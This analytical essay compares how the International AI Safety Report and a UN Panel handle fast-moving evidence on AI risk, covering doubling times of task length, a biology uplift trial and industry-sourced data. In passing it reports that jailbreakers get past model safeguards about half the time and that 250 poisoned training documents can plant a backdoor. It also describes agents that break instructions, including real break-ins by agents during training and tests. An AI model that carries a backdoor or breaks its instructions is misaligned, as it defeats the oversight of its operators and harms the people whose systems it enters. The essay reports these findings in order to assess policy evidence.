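The AI Safety Report and the UN Panel both use the phrase "evidence dilemma", but describe it differently. The AI Safety Report defines it as the problem of deciding about a new technology before there is strong evidence on its benefits or risks. Policymakers who act early may adopt rules that are useless or harmful, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN Panel mentions only the risk of waiting, which is that the evidence may arrive too late to act on.

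The first version is fairer to a government that hesitates. The second fits AI better if the evidence always arrives late, because a government that waits for proof will then never act in time.

The dilemma also affects what goes into a report. Bengio and colleagues say they concentrated on emerging risks because the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest. For those risks they had to rely partly on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. If they had insisted on evidence of real-world harm, they could have written little about these risks until the harm had happened.

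### The Key Updates

The *First Key Update* came out on 15 October 2025, eight and a half months after the first full edition. In the foreword, Bengio explained that a single yearly report was too slow because important changes in AI can happen within months, sometimes weeks.

The main reason for the update was a jump in AI abilities. Developers had trained models to work through problems step by step, and in July 2025 two AI systems reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The update also covered the safeguards companies had added against biological misuse. Readers learned about the Olympiad results three months after the event, instead of the seven months it would have taken if they had waited for the next full edition.

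The *Second Key Update*, published on 25 November, dealt with safeguards. It reported that at least 12 companies had published plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year before, and that skilled attackers, given ten attempts, could still get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time. Citing a study published that October, it also warned that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could give an attacker a hidden way to control some of its behaviour. That finding reached an international assessment less than two months after publication, which would be impossible under the IPCC's rules.

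The UN Panel's thematic briefs do a similar job. The September brief on AI agents appeared within three months of the incident that prompted it.

### How fast the tasks are getting longer

METR's "time horizon", the best-known measure of AI progress, allows a direct check on both reports. To calculate it, METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. A stricter version requires success 80% of the time.

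| Estimate | Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Since 2019 | About 7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| UN Panel's chart, July 2026 | Before October 2024 | 6.6 months |
| UN Panel's chart, July 2026 | Since October 2024 | 4.6 months |

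METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, shorter than the UN Panel's later range of four to seven months. Over two years, doubling every 89 days produces almost 300-fold growth, compared with 64-fold at the fast end of the Panel's range.

In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the time horizon values for recent systems by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). This weakens the 89-day estimate only a little. The doubling time would rise to about 93 days if the newest values fell by the full 20% and those from early 2024 did not change.

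There are better reasons for using the longer range. The 89-day estimate rests on two years of data and a small number of leading models, so one unusually good or bad model can change it a lot. Starting the data one year earlier lengthens the doubling time to 131 days. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months for the stricter 80% measure. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and nobody knows how well the trend applies outside software. A panel that wanted one range for the whole record could reasonably choose four to seven months.

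But the range looks like uncertainty about a single rate, whereas the Panel's own chart shows one rate until October 2024 and a faster one since. Readers who see only the executive summary can't tell that four months is a better guide than seven to how fast these abilities are growing now. The Panel took the chart from the research group Epoch AI, whose data ended in December 2025, so the newest data were half a year old when the report came out.

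By then METR had measured a much higher time horizon, at least 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026 and reported on in May. The leading model in its January table, released four months before that test, had reached 320 minutes. From that level, the time horizon would have grown to about 8 hours if it doubled every seven months, 11 hours if it doubled every four months, and 14 hours if it doubled every 89 days. The result is above all three, but METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours, and a single model may be well above the trend.

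The AI Safety Report is the clearer case of over-caution. Bengio and colleagues gave a doubling time of about seven months in several chapters, citing a 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues at METR. That paper's abstract adds that the trend may have accelerated in 2024, but Bengio and colleagues left this out where they used the figure. They could not have used METR's 89-day estimate, which was published two months after their deadline and only days before their report, although the possible acceleration had been in print since March 2025.

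The choice of doubling time affects when readers should expect powerful systems. Bengio and colleagues start from AI completing half-hour tasks with 80% success, and project that it will complete tasks lasting several days by 2030. From the same starting point, AI would manage a 40-hour task in August 2029 if the doubling time were seven months, but in January 2028 if it were four. If the shorter doubling time proved right, a government that had planned for the later date would have about a year and a half less to prepare than it expected.

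A forecast in the same chapter went out of date even faster. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had given AI an even chance of solving 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. According to the UN Panel, the best score had reached 88% by the spring of 2026, on a set that also includes harder problems. Bengio and colleagues had reported the forecast accurately, but the experts had expected slower progress. Readers could tell only because the forecast included numbers and dates.

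### Agents that break instructions

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had seen AI systems undermine human control in particular laboratory settings, but that current systems did not do so consistently in actual use. They also described the evidence on collusion between AI agents as limited. The UN Panel was a little firmer in July, writing that there were no scientific guarantees that agents would follow instructions and that "evidence is accumulating of cases where they already violate them".

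The incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face became public within weeks. The agents' break-ins were real, not simulated, though they began during training and tests rather than in a product customers were using.

The February statement seems fair given the evidence available then. The incident does not refute its main conclusion, because Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as leaving people with no clear way to regain it. But the incident did make their account of the evidence out of date. A minister who opens the report today will still read that "current systems" lack the necessary capabilities, and may not realise that "current" means 2025.

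The Panel's sentence has held up better because it described a trend. It was also vague enough to fit almost any later event, since another minor violation would have confirmed it as well as a serious break-in did. The Panel did not estimate how often agents break instructions or how much damage they might do.

Some of the behaviour had started in May, before the Panel finished writing. An assessment with no deadline would still have missed it, because the evidence was in one company's records, which outsiders had not seen. Faster drafting cannot shorten the delay before outsiders see such evidence.

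### A trial that supported restraint

Evidence on biological weapons shows the danger of drawing conclusions too quickly. By 2025, AI systems were doing very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite one in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems with virology procedures. They called the evidence of help in the real world "mixed" and said that larger studies were needed, rather than concluding from the test results that AI would soon let beginners do an expert's work.

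A larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026), came out the same month. It was a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and one group could also use AI models. Participants attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of making a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

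If Bengio and colleagues had written that AI enables novices to do such work, the best experiment so far would have contradicted them almost at once. The same experiment casts some doubt on the UN Panel's later claim that AI is lowering the expertise needed. The earlier test results measured only knowledge of the answers to written questions, which is different from the ability to keep cells alive in a dish.

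But the trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help, because so few people finished in either group that it could have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. People with AI did better in four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was significant either. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

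The participants also used models from the middle of 2025. A careful trial takes months to run and analyse, so companies had released stronger models by the time this one was published. The trial supports the restraint Bengio and colleagues showed in February, but a government can't use it to judge how much the models of late 2026 would help a novice.

### Evidence from the companies

The quickest way to shorten the delay is to use what AI companies publish about their own systems. They test a model before anyone else can, and often post the results on the day of release. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones, and that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few independent researchers can repeat the companies' work. Climate scientists have no comparable problem, because oil companies don't control the satellites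 and thermometers that measure the climate.

This reliance affected the balance of the evidence on biological risk. The strongest finding of real help that Bengio and colleagues report comes from Anthropic's own account of two of its models. In that study, models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, mostly with few participants and older models. Anthropic's result may well be right, and it measured different tasks from the later trial.

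A company may exaggerate what its models can do to attract customers and investors, or play down a danger to avoid regulation. Its staff may also be mistaken. The UN Panel writes that AI developers are "reportedly" using AI to generate 75% of their new code, and links this to a feedback loop that could speed up progress. But the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster the work gets done. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced programmers believed AI was making them more productive, although it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks.

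The Panel's user figure has a similar weakness. Its executive summary states that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. A footnote much later explains that the providers report their own user numbers and that none publishes a comparable total. Adding the companies' figures would double-count anyone who uses two chatbots. The total may be correct, but a reader of the summary can't tell that it depends on the companies' own counts.

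Evidence about attacks also comes largely from the AI companies. Bengio and colleagues explain that most of what is known about criminals' use of AI comes from incident reports and security firms, which rarely show whether AI made the difference. Leaving out the companies' reports would have been worse, because only a company can see what people ask its models to do.

Independent testing would help, but it takes time and requires access that companies can refuse. The UN Panel notes that aviation and medicine have rigorous outside assessment and that AI has nothing similar. Until AI has it, authors must choose between reporting a company's result while it is new and waiting for an independent check that may never happen.

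Assessment writers can at least label evidence that comes from AI companies. The UK government's principles require the AI Safety Report to be open about its sources and to acknowledge the limits of the evidence. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside every reference published by an AI company or written mostly by company staff. Readers of a chapter can therefore see which claims rely on industry sources, but not whether anyone has checked those claims. The executive summary has no references, so it has no asterisks.
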